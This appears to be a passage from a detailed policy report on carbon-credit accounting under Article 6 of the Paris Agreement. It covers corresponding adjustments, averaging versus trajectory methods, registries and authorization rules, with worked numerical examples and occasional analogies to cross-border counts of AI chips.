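| Host | 1,000 | −100 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
| User | 400 | 0 | +100 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,400 | −100 | +100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |

If the user added the 100 megawatts and the host did not subtract them, both would report meeting their targets. Together they would report 1,500 megawatts, but only 1,400 would exist. A count of AI chips would work the same way. The state where the chips are located would subtract the capacity that foreigners rent, and the users' state would add it.

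Countries have to record these ITMOs in a separate registry account for each unit of measurement. A country that sells 100 megawatts of wind power and buys 100 hectares of new forest therefore keeps two accounts and adjusts two indicators, and it can't offset one against the other.

A country that trades in megawatts must also report a yearly emissions balance, which requires converting the megawatts into tonnes. The result depends on what the new capacity replaces. For example, 100 megawatts of wind turbines running at an average of 35 percent of capacity generate about 307,000 megawatt-hours a year. If they replace coal power that emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they avoid about 276,000 tonnes. They avoid about 123,000 tonnes if they replace gas power that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and almost nothing if they replace hydropower. The annex requires the countries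 to publish a conservative conversion method that suits the place and period of the project, but it doesn't prescribe any conversion factors.

Paragraph 9 applies the same signs to every such unit, but they work only where a higher number is better. The UNFCCC manual mentions a goal of reducing the continuous flooding of rice fields, a source of methane, by 200 hectares a year. If a host used the flooded area as its indicator and subtracted the hectares it had sold, the sale would make its record look better. This is probably a drafting oversight, and governments can avoid the problem by choosing an indicator that rises with progress, such as the number of hectares they have stopped flooding.

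Some first NDCs consist of policies without any numbers. A country with such an NDC estimates the emissions in the categories that its policies and the traded project affect, then adds and subtracts tonnes as it would for an ordinary emissions target.

### Cuts outside the host's target

After years of argument, governments decided in Glasgow that a host should adjust even for a cut that its own NDC doesn't cover. The annex has separate paragraphs for cuts inside and outside the NDC, but the requirement is the same in both, as the UNFCCC (2022) also noted in slides on the new rules.

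So in the earlier example, in which A sells B 5 million tonnes of methane cuts that A's NDC doesn't cover, A also has to cut 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to get back to its target. In effect, it has to cut 10 million tonnes to sell 5 million.

If the methane cut costs 20 dollars a tonne and the extra carbon dioxide cut costs 25, A can sell at 50 dollars and keep 5 dollars a tonne. If the extra cut costs 35 dollars, A loses 5 dollars a tonne and has no reason to sell, so some cheap, real cuts will never happen.

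A commentary from Maritime London, a shipping industry body, calls the rule an "illogical outcome" and blames a political compromise. The criticism is fair on the arithmetic, since only B was going to count the methane cut. But the rule is meant to remove a host's incentive to keep sectors out of its next NDC, and it also creates an incentive to include them.

Suppose A's farms emit methane equivalent to 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and A adopts a new target of 130 million tonnes for both gases together. When it sells the 5 million tonnes of methane cuts, its emissions fall from 130 million to 125 million, and the corresponding adjustment brings its balance back to 130 million. A therefore meets its target without the extra 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide cuts it would have needed if the target had left out methane. The annex doesn't require any country to update its NDC, so A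 can choose whether to include methane.

Requiring an adjustment for every cut also means that nobody has to work out which share of a project's credits falls inside the NDC target. A biogas plant on a farm, for example, can reduce methane from manure, carbon dioxide from cooking fuel and the loss of forest to firewood, and an NDC may cover only some of these.

The rule is less effective at ensuring the quality of credits. When a cut is inside the host country's target, the host has a reason to check that it is real, because an exaggerated credit adds more to its emissions balance than the project takes off its emissions. The host lacks that reason when the cut is outside the target, because its covered emissions don't change and the adjustment adds the same amount to its balance whether or not the cut is real.

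The burden may also be heaviest for poor countries, which often leave a sector out of their NDCs because they can't yet measure its emissions. The annex provides for recognising the special circumstances of the least developed countries and small island states, but it doesn't exempt them from adjusting.

### How a host can oversell

A host oversells when it transfers so many tonnes that it can no longer meet its own target. This can happen even if every sale looks profitable.

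Suppose A needs to cut its emissions from 105 million tonnes to 100 million and has two ways to do it. The wind farm would save 5 million tonnes at 20 dollars a tonne, and insulating buildings would save 5 million at 70 dollars a tonne. If A builds the wind farm and keeps the cut, it meets its target for 100 million dollars.

If A sells the wind farm's cut to B for 50 dollars a tonne, it receives 250 million dollars. But it then has to pay 100 million for the wind farm and 350 million for the insulation, so meeting its target costs 200 million dollars after the sale. That is 100 million more than it would have paid without the sale, even though the price was 30 dollars a tonne above the cost of the wind farm's cut. A should compare the price with the 70 dollars a tonne that the replacement will cost, not with the 20 dollars that the wind farm's cut costs.

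Governments can easily get this wrong. They may authorize a project years before the target date, when they don't know how fast the economy will grow or what other cuts will cost. If the payment goes to a private project owner, the government can't use it to pay for a replacement.

One precaution is for a country to keep its cheap emissions cuts and sell only the expensive ones. The Center on Global Energy Policy gives the example of Zambia, which aims to sell credits only from costly measures such as replacing transformers in its power distribution network. Buyers pay more for such credits, but they can be more confident that nobody would have made the cuts without the sale.

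A host that has oversold can buy ITMOs from another country and subtract them. It can also miss its target, since the Paris Agreement doesn't oblige it to meet it. In that case, A and B together emit 160 million tonnes against combined targets of 155 million, just as they did when both counted the same cut. So the adjustment can't guarantee that total emissions stay within the targets, but it does make the shortfall visible and clearly A's.

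A host with a weak target may never face this problem. If A had promised only to stay below 120 million tonnes, its balance of 105 million would be well within the target, and it could sell the wind farm's cut without replacing it. This is a version of Kyoto's "hot air", and the formula doesn't reveal it. The annex does require countries to ensure that their trading doesn't lead to a net increase in emissions, an issue the Madrid talks had left undecided. It also provides for further "safeguards and limits", but governments hadn't agreed on any by April 2025, according to the UNFCCC manual.

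### The settlement on UN credits

Brazilian business leaders had been urging their government to help resolve the dispute, but only in the last days of the conference did Brazil signal that it would compromise on adjustments for credits from the UN mechanism. On 11 November, the International Emissions Trading Association reported "a bit of a breakthrough" in a statement quoted by S&P Global.

Under the final rule, decision 3/CMA.3, the host must tell the Supervisory Body whether it authorizes a project's credits for use towards NDCs or for other international mitigation purposes. Authorized credits are ITMOs, and the host must adjust for them at first transfer, as it would for any other ITMOs. The host makes no adjustment for unauthorized credits, but other countries may not use them towards their NDCs and airlines may not use them towards their obligations.

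Governments also settled the earlier dispute over whether moving a credit out of the mechanism's own registry counts as a transfer. The adopted UNFCCC text applies the term "first transfer" to these moves, including the deductions for the Adaptation Fund and for cancellation.

Under this rule, two countries can no longer use the same new UN credit towards their NDCs, which is what the European Union and its allies had wanted most. Brazil kept the right to host projects under the mechanism and count the cuts towards its own target, as long as it doesn't authorize the credits for use elsewhere. The decision left open what a company could claim if it bought an unauthorized credit.

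### Old credits that escaped adjustment

Brazil and India got part of what they wanted on old credits from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). A country may use a CDM credit for an emissions cut made before 2021 only towards its first NDC, and only if the project was registered on or after 1 January 2013. The credit must move to the new mechanism's registry, which labels it as a pre-2021 reduction. The host country makes no adjustment, and the credit is exempt from the Adaptation Fund levy.

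Using these old credits makes total reported emissions lower than actual emissions. Suppose A and B don't trade with each other and A has reached 100 million tonnes on its own. B emits 60 million tonnes, buys 5 million old credits and reports 55 million. The two balances add up to 155 million tonnes, but actual emissions are 160 million. B has subtracted 5 million tonnes that no host country has added, and the cuts behind the credits took place before the current targets applied.

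Gilles Dufrasne of Carbon Market Watch called these "zombie credits" in a statement published in *COP26* on the New Zealand news site Scoop. He warned that they could be "cleansing climate targets on paper" for the next decade. How much damage they do depends on how many governments want to use them. The secretariat's earlier estimate of several billion available credits measured only supply, and was made before governments agreed on the 2013 cut-off.

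The cut-off excludes credits from earlier projects unless governments decide otherwise. Governments also excluded the CDM's temporary forestry credits. They made no similar exception for surplus Kyoto allowances such as Australia's.

Existing CDM projects could also apply to join the new mechanism until the end of 2023, and their host governments had until the end of 2025 to approve. Any emission cuts they make from 2021 onward fall under the new rules, so the host has to make an adjustment if it authorizes the credits. But the projects could keep using their old CDM methods to calculate those cuts until their crediting period ended or until the end of 2025, whichever came first.

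## Targets set for a single year: a gap left open since 2021

Projects cut emissions and earn credits every year, but most NDCs set a target for a single year, usually 2030. *Averaging or multi-year accounting?* (Schneider and Siemons, 2021), a study for the German environment ministry, examines how this mismatch affects the accounts. The balance used to judge whether a country has met such a target covers one year, but the country's trades may span ten. In Glasgow, governments let each country choose between two methods of fitting the trades into the target year. If a host and its buyer choose different methods, tonnes can disappear from the accounts even though both methods are permitted.

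### The permitted methods

Under paragraph 7 of the annex that the UNFCCC published, a country with a single-year target can draw an indicative trajectory, which is a path of yearly emissions leading to the target, or use a budget, which is one total for all the years. The UNFCCC manual gives the example of a country that emitted 46.75 million tonnes in 2020 and has promised to emit 27.5 million in 2030. A straight path between the two falls by 1.925 million tonnes a year. Each year the country takes its emissions, adds all the ITMOs it first transferred, subtracts all those it used, and compares the balance with the path.

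The alternative is averaging, in which the country adds up its ITMOs since the start of the NDC period, divides by the number of years that have passed, and enters the result. Only the entry for the target year counts, and earlier entries are indicative. Schneider and Siemons work through an example in which a host country's sales grow from zero in 2026 to 4 million tonnes in 2030.

| (million tonnes) | Cuts sold | Total so far | Entry under averaging |
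|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2028 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2029 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2030 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

This host has sold 4 million tonnes of cuts made in 2030, but it adds only 2 million to its 2030 balance.

A country with a multi-year target must use a trajectory or a budget, enter its trades every year, and apply them cumulatively at the end of the period. The annex doesn't require the cumulative step from a country that draws a trajectory towards a single-year target.

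A country states its method in its initial report and must use it for the whole NDC period. Its trading partners can use a different one. A draft from the 2018 talks in Katowice would have required both sides of a trade to use the same method, but the adopted text has no such rule.

The choice of method affects the result even for a country that trades very little. For the country in the manual whose balance for 2030 was 89.88 million tonnes, averaging would raise the figure to 90.13 million. The Pacific Alliance (2023), a trade bloc of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, warned in a training exercise for officials that the method could decide whether a country meets its NDC.

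The annex rules out a net increase in emissions and requires adjustments to be "representative". Governments asked their technical advisers to propose, by November 2022, how to draw trajectories and how to show that an average is representative by measuring how far each year's volume differs from it. Governments have not yet adopted rules on either point. A reviewer could therefore object that an average far from the yearly volumes breaks the general principle, but there is no agreed threshold for how large the difference can be.

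### Nine million tonnes missing in 2030

Suppose country A has promised to emit no more than 100 million tonnes in 2030 and is on course to emit exactly that. Country B has promised to emit no more than 55 million but expects to emit 65 million. B pays for a project in A that cuts 10 million tonnes, all in 2030, and A sells no other cuts between 2021 and 2030.

A averages, so it divides the 10 million by ten years and adds 1 million. B uses a trajectory and subtracts the full 10 million.

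| 2030 (million tonnes) | Emitted | Entry | Adjusted balance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (averaging) | 90 | +1 | 91 | 100 |
| Country B (trajectory) | 65 | −10 | 55 | 55 |
| Total | 155 | −9 | 146 | 155 |

The two countries emit 155 million tonnes and report 146 million. This gives A 9 million tonnes of unearned room under its target. If A lets its emissions rise to 99 million, it reports 100 million and still meets its target, but the two countries together emit 164 million against combined targets of 155 million. As with double claiming, a registry wouldn't reveal the error.

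If B averaged too, it would subtract only 1 million, and the balances would again add up to 155 million. But B would report 64 million and miss its target. With averaging, B would have to use 100 million ITMOs over the decade to cover a gap of 10 million tonnes in 2030, so a buyer in B's position has a strong reason to prefer the trajectory.

The two averages can also differ if the countries' NDC periods have different lengths. Suppose the 10 million tonnes come from cuts made between 2026 and 2030, A's period runs from 2021 to 2030, and B's runs from 2026 to 2030. A divides by ten and adds 1 million tonnes, while B divides by five and subtracts 2 million. Common time frames for NDCs apply only from 2031.

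Counts of AI chips could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the host state deducted the average number of chips that foreigners rented over the year, while the user state added the number its firms were renting on 31 December. If rentals surged in December, both states would count many of the same chips.

### Sales before the target year

Under the Glasgow timing rule, the host country makes its entry for the year of the emissions cut, called the vintage, and the using country makes its entry for the year of use. The manual requires the vintage to fall within the using country's NDC period.

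Under this rule, B can't save a cut from 2029 for a target in 2035, and A can't shift its addition into a year when it has room to spare. But the two entries can still fall in different years, and with single-year targets only one of those years counts.

Suppose A uses a trajectory this time and sells B 10 million tonnes of cuts made in 2025. A's trajectory for 2025 is 110 million tonnes, and the project has cut A's emissions from 110 million to 100 million. B keeps the ITMOs until 2030.

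| (million tonnes) | Emitted | Entry | Adjusted balance | Trajectory or target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in 2025 | 100 | +10 | 110 | 110 |
| A in 2030 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B in 2030 | 65 | −10 | 55 | 55 |

A's reported figure for its target year does not reflect the sale. In 2030 the two countries together emit 165 million tonnes but report 155 million, and both meet their targets.

If the 2025 cut was real, this does not raise total emissions over the decade, because A emitted 10 million tonnes less in 2025 and B emitted 10 million more in 2030. But suppose the project saved nothing and A emitted 110 million tonnes in 2025. A's balance for that year would be 120 million, 10 million above its trajectory. A would have to make up the difference under a ten-year budget, but if its target covers only 2030, it still reports 100 million for that year and loses nothing by selling credits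 for a cut that never happened. A, as the host, therefore has as little reason to check the quality of a 2025 cut as it has to check cuts in a sector its NDC leaves out, because both fall outside its target.

Negotiators saw this problem before Glasgow, and averaging partly addresses it. If A had averaged, it would have added 1 million tonnes in 2030 for the sale in 2025, but B would still have subtracted 10 million.

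### When averaging raises emissions

Schneider and Siemons modelled two countries to find out how much the choice of method matters. Without trade, each country would emit 10 million tonnes a year from 2026 to 2030, and each has a target of 10 million tonnes for 2030. In every scenario, the countries trade 10 million ITMOs over the five years. Each country's yearly volume of ITMOs grows, stays level or shrinks, and each country uses either averaging or a multi-year method (a trajectory or a budget), which gives 36 combinations.

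Combined emissions stay the same in 18 of them, can rise in nine and can fall in nine. Emissions never change when both countries use a multi-year method. The model assumes that every credit is real and that a government with room to spare under its target will use up that room.

Averaging leaves the host with growing sales room for extra emissions. Its emissions fall to 6 million tonnes in 2030, it adds an adjustment of 2 million, and it reports 8 million against a target of 10 million. It could therefore emit 2 million tonnes more in 2030 and still meet its target, which would mean about 5 million more over the whole period if its emissions follow a straight line. Alternatively, it could sell another 10 million credits without cutting emissions to back them, because averaging adds only a fifth of them to the 2030 balance.

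The error is reversed for a host with shrinking sales. It adds 2 million tonnes in a year when it sold nothing, so it must cut emissions further to meet its target.

The 36 combinations aren't equally likely, so the even split between higher and lower emissions is not a forecast. Trading under Article 6 started from nothing, so volumes will probably grow up to 2030. Schneider and Siemons also expected airlines to need more credits each year. A host whose sales are growing has an easier target if it uses averaging, while a buyer whose purchases are growing is better off with a trajectory. If both governments choose the method that suits them, the resulting combination raises emissions.

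In *Averaging or multi-year accounting?*, the version published in *Climate Policy*, Siemons and Schneider (2022) also found that governments free to choose their accounting method can pick whichever demands less effort in each NDC period, and that together those choices can undermine the accounts. They recommended that all countries move towards multi-year targets or trajectories, with international guidance and review to stop governments from inflating them.

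### The case for averaging

Averaging works properly when yearly volumes are steady. If A sells 1 million tonnes of cuts every year for ten years, the average is 1 million, which equals the cuts it sold from 2030. In the model, averaging by a country with level volumes doesn't change its effort. A host that mostly keeps old Clean Development Mechanism projects running and starts few new ones could fit this case. Averaging is also simple, and a government that uses it doesn't have to draw up a trajectory.

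That defence holds if sales are steady, and the test of representativeness that governments never finished would have required them to be. But even with steady sales there is a second problem, because emissions in the target year may be unusual.

Suppose a host normally emits 10 million tonnes a year but emits 9 million in 2030 because heavy rain filled its hydropower reservoirs. Under a budget, that leaves 1 million tonnes to spare, or nothing if an earlier dry year has already used them up. With five-year averaging, each ITMO adds only a fifth of a tonne to the 2030 balance, so the host can sell 5 million ITMOs without further cuts. With ten-year averaging, it can sell 10 million.

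A buyer that has a cold winter in 2030 faces the opposite problem and needs five or ten ITMOs for every tonne above its target. Neither government will know the figure until it compiles its 2030 inventory, after the period has ended. Schneider and Siemons thought this uncertainty could make cautious governments sell less and buy more than they need, which would help the climate. They also thought some hosts might wait for the final figure and then sell credits from projects that had been running for years.

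### Generous trajectories

A multi-year method avoids these distortions only if the trajectory is realistic, and each government sets its own. The annex requires the trajectory to be "consistent" with achieving the NDC, which gives governments a lot of discretion.

Two examples in the UNFCCC manual show how much a country's total allowed emissions depend on the path chosen to reach a single-year target. In both, a country emits 200 million tonnes in 2020 and has a target of 150 million for 2030. If the path is a straight line, the country can emit 1,725 million tonnes from 2021 to 2030. If the path first climbs to a peak of 225 million in 2025, it can emit 1,975 million, which is 250 million more for the same target. For a fast-growing economy, the peak may be an honest projection. For any other country, it would create a surplus that the government could sell without cutting emissions, much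 like Kyoto's "hot air".

The sums are also easy to get wrong. The manual gives the straight-line budget as 1,775 million tonnes, but the eleven years in its own table add up to 1,925 million. The total for the ten years from 2021 doesn't match the manual's figure either.

In another of the manual's examples, a country's adjusted emissions from 2023 to 2030 total 909 million tonnes. That is 10 million above its cumulative trajectory but 191 million below the budget the manual assumes for it. The budget averages 137.5 million tonnes a year, more than the country emits in any year. The figures are illustrative, but a real government could choose an equally loose budget and pass every year's comparison.

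Schneider and Siemons considered a straight line the most objective default, although the starting point would still matter. They also suggested that governments drop budgets from the list of options, because a country with an unused budget may come to see it as something to sell.

### What countries have chosen

Governments had submitted 17 initial reports by 31 October 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (2025). The document doesn't count how many governments chose each method, and it lists the method among the points they most often failed to explain fully.

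Switzerland, an early buyer, describes its NDC as both a single-year and a multi-year target in its *Initial Report* (2023). It implements the target for 2030 through an emission budget for 2021 to 2030, according to an update of the NDC (Switzerland, 2024). ITMOs that it uses in any of those years therefore count in full.

Ghana, which sells to Switzerland, has planned to average. Its *Article 6, Paragraph 2 Initial Report* (2023), for a project to grow rice with lower emissions, gives the same ten-year NDC period. By March 2026 Ghana had authorized 12.7 million tonnes for transfer across all its buyers, according to its answers published by the UNFCCC (2026). If it transfers all of these tonnes from cuts made by 2030 and averages them over the ten years, it will add 1.27 million tonnes to its 2030 balance.

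That would be the right amount if Ghana's projects delivered the same volume every year from 2021. But its first transfer to Switzerland was only 11,700 tonnes, so the cuts it sells from 2030 may well exceed the average. Schneider and Siemons found higher emissions for some pairs of countries, including an averaging host with growing sales and a buyer with a budget. The damage so far is negligible because the volumes are still small.

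The European Union could bring much larger volumes. *Using international carbon credits towards EU 2040 climate target*, from Öko-Institut, the German research institute where Schneider and Siemons work, notes that the EU's climate law and its NDC will both set a single-year target again. Climate & Company (2025) calculated how many credits the EU might use between 2036 and 2040 if it can count up to 232 million tonnes in 2040. If its use grows from 141 million tonnes in 2036 to 232 million in 2040, it needs about 932 million credits. If it averages its use over the five years and wants to subtract the full 232 million in 2040, it needs five times that amount, or 1,160 million credits.

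If the EU averaged while its use of credits was growing, it could subtract only about 186 million tonnes in 2040, a fifth of the 932 million. It would then have to cut another 46 million tonnes at home or buy more credits, so the trajectory is the easier choice for the EU as well. If its suppliers average and their sales also grow, the mismatch between Ghana and Switzerland would recur on a far larger scale. Öko-Institut's *Conditions for using international carbon credits towards the EU climate target* recommends multi-year accounting in both the EU and the countries it buys from. ICAP, a forum for governments that run emissions trading systems, likewise found that multi-year targets make robust accounting easier.

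### The review from 2028

Under the Glasgow decision, governments are to begin reviewing the guidance in 2028 and finish by 2030. Their technical advisers are to consider other adjustment methods and work on guidance for a single method that would apply from 2031. The decision doesn't specify which method, and governments could still fail to agree on one.

A single method and common NDC periods would prevent the mismatch in which A added 1 million tonnes and B subtracted 10 million. They wouldn't necessarily deal with the sale from 2025. To do that, governments would also have to compare each country's emissions with its trajectory over the whole period, as they already do for multi-year targets.

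The present rules will apply to 2030 targets in any case. Gold Standard's *Complying with Article 6.2 Reporting Requirements* (2026), a guide for officials by a carbon-crediting organisation, explains that countries apply their chosen method in the transparency reports due every two years, starting at the end of 2024. Inventories take time to compile, so most figures for 2030 will probably appear in the reports due at the end of 2032. Governments are therefore supposed to agree on a replacement about two years before they can see how the current methods worked in 2030, the year they were meant for.

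## Registries and changes to authorizations, 2022–2026

Under any accounting method, a country and its trading partners need matching figures for the tonnes it has transferred and used. The Glasgow decision named the parts of a tracking system but left most of the design open. Governments agreed on the basic design in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2022 (decision 6/CMA.4). According to the UNFCCC's *Article 6 Decisions and Documentation*, the next year's talks in Dubai ended without a decision on trades between countries. Governments completed the rules in Baku, Azerbaijan, in November 2024 (decision 4/CMA.6), but a year later much of the software they had ordered still didn't exist.

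### The parts of the system

Every country that trades ITMOs must have a registry or access to one. Under the design in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2023), a registry holds accounts for ITMOs and records what happens to each one. A country without its own registry can use the international registry, which the treaty's secretariat runs and which has a separate section for each country. The secretariat maintains the software, but each country remains responsible for tracking its projects and avoiding double counting.

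Registries record transactions as they happen. The Article 6 database collects and compares the annual reports that governments file about those transactions. Both the database and the international registry are part of the centralized accounting and reporting platform, a website where the public can read authorizations and reports.

The UN crediting mechanism issues its credits in its own registry. This registry connects to the international registry so that a country can move authorized credits into its own section there.

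The platform also assigns codes so that two governments reporting on the same project describe it the same way. For example, CA0002 is the rice project in Ghana that sells to Switzerland.

### One block of ITMOs from issuance to use

Suppose A authorizes the wind farm's emission cuts in 2025 for use towards B's NDC. The wind farm cuts emissions by 5 million tonnes in 2026. In 2027 a crediting programme checks the figure and issues 5 million credits in its own registry, and A's registry records 5 million matching ITMOs. Each ITMO has an identifier with at least five parts. The codes in this example are made up.

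| Part of the identifier | Example |
|---|---|
| Cooperative approach (the arrangement between the countries) | CA0900 |
| Registry where the ITMO originated | REG-A |
| Country that makes the first transfer | A |
| Serial number | 1 to 5,000,000 |
| Vintage (year of the cut) | 2026 |

The third part shows which country's balance must go up, and the vintage shows the year. None of the five parts names the current owner, so the identifier can stay the same if B sells the ITMO to another country. Governments can report consecutive serial numbers as a block, so all 5 million tonnes fit on one line until somebody splits the block.

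| Date | Event | Who records it | Effect on the balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Authorization | A | None yet |
| June 2027 | First transfer | A | A adds 5 million tonnes for 2026 |
| June 2027 | Acquisition | B | None |
| October 2029 | Use towards the NDC | B | B subtracts 5 million tonnes for 2029 |

B's balance doesn't change when it acquires the ITMOs, because it might still resell or cancel them. Registries must record those events too.

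The credits themselves remain in the crediting programme's registry. If nobody cancels or locks them there, their owner could sell them to a company while B counts the matching ITMOs. The yearly table that governments file therefore has separate columns for the ITMO identifiers and the serial numbers of the underlying credits, so readers can trace one to the other.

### Comparing two countries' tables

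The Glasgow annex, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* for 2021, requires each trading country to report a year's transactions by 15 April of the following year. A and B would both report the 2027 transfer by 15 April 2028, and B would report its use of the ITMOs by 15 April 2030. A country must file its initial report before or with its first yearly table.

The table is a spreadsheet with a cover sheet and separate sheets for authorizations, transactions, holdings and authorized companies. Its official name is the "agreed electronic format", although the version from Baku is still a draft and governments plan to consider technical improvements in 2028. Readers can use the holdings sheet to check a country's figures against each other. If B starts 2029 with 5 million ITMOs, uses 2 million and makes no other transactions, it should end the year with 3 million, so a reported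 balance of 5 million would mean that at least one of its entries is wrong.

In the main check, software in the database compares the amounts that one country reports as transferred with the amounts that the other reports as acquired. Suppose A and B file these figures for 2027.

| Serial numbers | First transferred, according to A | Acquired, according to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0 |
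| 3,000,001–4,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 0 |
| 4,500,001–5,000,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Total | 4,500,000 | 5,000,000 | 500,000 |

If nobody corrected this and B used all its ITMOs, A would add 4.5 million tonnes and B would subtract 5 million. Their combined balances would total 159.5 million tonnes, half a million less than they emitted.

The software can find the missing block, but it doesn't show which government made the mistake. A may have left out a transfer, or B may have entered a purchase that fell through. Or B's registry may have dated the last block 31 December 2027 and A's dated it 2 January 2028, in which case each table is correct by its own registry's date. The Sharm el-Sheikh rules are meant to prevent such disputes between connected registries. The registries must exchange data on each transfer and reconcile their records, and neither country should be able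 to deny later that a transfer took place or dispute its date.

A government can run the check on a draft before filing it. After filing, the secretariat publishes one of three results: the check found no inconsistencies, it found some, or the information for the check wasn't available. If B files no table, A's transfer gets the third result, which is easy to mistake for a pass.

A country whose figures don't match must file revised tables until they do. In the meantime, the Baku text only "requests" governments not to count the mismatched ITMOs towards their NDCs. The software doesn't stop B from subtracting them anyway, so the pressure on B comes from publicity and from expert reviews of its reports. In the last days of the talks, governments also softened the duty to resolve mismatches, from "every reasonable effort" in the draft of 21 November (UNFCCC, *Matters relating to cooperative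 approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2*, 2024) to "reasonable efforts" in the version they adopted two days later.

### Errors in tables that match

The two countries' tables can agree and still be wrong. If the wind farm saved only 3 million tonnes but the programme issued 5 million credits, both countries would report 5 million and pass the check. It also doesn't catch the problem with single-year targets. When A averages and B uses a trajectory, both can correctly report a transfer of 10 million tonnes. The 9 million tonnes drop out of the accounts afterwards, when each country calculates its entry for 2030.

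Sales to airlines and companies are harder to check because only one government files a table. Suppose A has specified that the first transfer takes place when an airline cancels the credits. The cancellation happens in a crediting programme's registry, and A must learn of it before making its entry. The Baku decision requires A to have "robust arrangements" for learning of such cancellations. If A is never notified, its table will omit the credits, and there will be no other country's table to compare it with.

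Governments may also mark information as confidential, though they should explain why. The expert reviewers can still see it, but outsiders can't repeat the check.

The international registry fills in its users' yearly tables automatically, which should prevent many typing errors. But if A and B both use it, their tables may draw on the same entry and will then match even if that entry is wrong. Two tallies of AI compute would have the same weakness if the host state and the user state both copied their figures from one cloud company's invoices.

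### Should a registry hold units or record amounts?

The Sharm el-Sheikh decision left open what the international registry would be able to do, and governments were still divided over this when they met in Baku. One kind of registry holds units. When 5 million units move from A's account to B's, they leave A's account, so A can't send them again. The other kind records amounts. The government's registry records that A transferred 5 million tonnes to B, while any credits that exist stay in a programme's registry.

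Recording amounts is simpler, and it suits governments that don't trade individual credits, such as two that link their carbon markets and settle the net flow once a year. But the registry can't prevent A from recording a transfer of tonnes that A no longer controls, and nobody finds the mistake until someone compares the records.

Holding units prevents that kind of mistake, and a UN registry that could issue them would help governments that have no system of their own and would otherwise depend on private crediting programmes. But buyers could easily assume that the UN had approved the units in its registry, when under Article 6.2 the host country chooses the methods and no international body vets the credits. Some of the wording that governments adopted in Baku seems to address this concern.

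Under the UNFCCC's published text, the international registry remains a tracking system. The secretariat must separately offer any country that asks a service for issuing its mitigation outcomes as units, on the same timetable as the registry. This service must connect to the international registry. Under the text, the service implies no endorsement of the units' quality and gives governments collectively no power to supervise national registries.

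For credits from the UN mechanism, the connection to the international registry must let countries both view the holdings and history of authorized credits and transfer the credits themselves, the two functions that were in dispute. A country with its own registry may also connect it directly to the mechanism's registry.

Countries' stated preferences suggest that demand for the issuing service is real but limited. According to the UNFCCC, the secretariat had heard from 61 Parties by 31 October 2025. Of these, 38 preferred a section in the international registry, 27 wanted to connect their own registry, 19 were interested in the issuing service and 16 asked for help building a national registry. Some chose several options, and none of the answers is binding. The compromise gave each camp most of what it wanted, but it also required the secretariat to build more software when it was already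 short of money.

### What an authorization must contain

The Carbon Market Institute's *Article 6.2 Factsheet* (2024) explains that an authorization can cover the cooperative approach, the ITMOs and the participating companies or other bodies. A government may authorize all three in one document or in a series of steps.

The Baku decision lists 14 items for the authorization to include. Besides the dates, uses, vintages and first-transfer event, a government must identify the rules and methods behind the credits, the registry where it tracks the ITMOs, and the registry that holds the underlying credits. It must also give the gases and units of measurement. If the first transfer depends on the credits being issued, used or cancelled, the period of validity must include a final date for that event. Without such a date, A could have to make entries for old credits long after it had planned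 its next target.

The quantity is on the list only "if applicable", so country A can authorize everything the wind farm saves between 2026 and 2030 without setting a limit. If A plans for 5 million tonnes a year and the wind farm delivers 6 million, A will have sold 5 million tonnes more over the five years than it meant to. Governments can still include a cap, which would be an easy way to guard against overselling.

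Governments have to name the participating countries and companies only "if known", a qualification that wasn't in the draft of 21 November. Climate & Company's *COP29 Comprehensive Article 6 Debrief* (2024) calls this a setback for transparency. There is a practical reason for the qualification, since a host can't name an airline that will buy the credits four years later. But it also helps a government that doesn't want to name a buyer, because outsiders can't easily show what the government knew.

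If country A authorizes the same credits for both NDCs and airlines, two different events could count as the first transfer. Under the Baku rules, whichever comes first triggers the adjustment. Suppose A has specified cancellation as the first transfer for airline use, and it transfers the credits to country B in 2027. A must record the first transfer in 2027, even if B later sells the credits to an airline that cancels them in 2029.

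The platform is supposed to publish every authorization along with any later changes. The secretariat also has to provide a standard form, but governments don't have to use it.

### Changing or revoking an authorization

A government may change an authorization only as the authorization's terms allow. The change doesn't affect ITMOs that the government has already first transferred, unless the trading countries agreed otherwise in those terms. Revocation is presumably the most drastic kind of change. The decision doesn't discuss it separately, but the yearly table has an optional column for the conditions under which a government can revoke a company's authorization.

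The line is at first transfer because the host has made its entry by then and the buyer may have made its own. Suppose A has transferred the 5 million tonnes and B has used them. A then falls behind on its target, revokes the authorization and removes the 5 million tonnes from its balance.

| (million tonnes) | Emitted | Before revocation | A alone reverses its entry | Both reverse their entries |
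|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (host) | 100 | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| Country B (user) | 60 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 160 | 155 | 160 |

If only A reverses its entry, the result is the double claiming that the adjustment was meant to prevent. If both countries reverse their entries, the accounts are correct again, but B has paid 250 million dollars and misses its target.

A revocation is easier to handle if B still holds some of the ITMOs. Say B has used 2 million and kept 3 million. The two governments could cancel the authorization for the 3 million, and A would then add 2 million tonnes while B subtracts 2 million. Their balances would be 102 and 58 million, still 160 million in total. The exception for agreed terms could be useful in such a case. The decision allows it only if the accounting avoids double counting, but doesn't specify the steps.

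Before first transfer, A can revoke without affecting either country's balance, because neither has made an entry, but revoking harms whoever paid for the wind farm. How long this risk lasts depends on the trigger the host has chosen. In the earlier example, A authorized credits for airlines in 2025, the programme issued them in 2027 and an airline cancelled some in 2029. If issuance is the trigger, the credits are safe from 2027 onwards. Cancellation is the safest trigger for the host, but it exposes buyers to the most risk, because A could in principle revoke the authorization until 2029, when a trader or airline may have owned the credits for two years.

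The Baku decision limits this delay for sales to airlines and similar buyers. The host must record the first transfer by 31 December of the year before it files its report on the end of the NDC period. For a cut made in 2030, with the report due at the end of 2032, the deadline is 31 December 2031.

### Freedom for hosts and certainty for buyers

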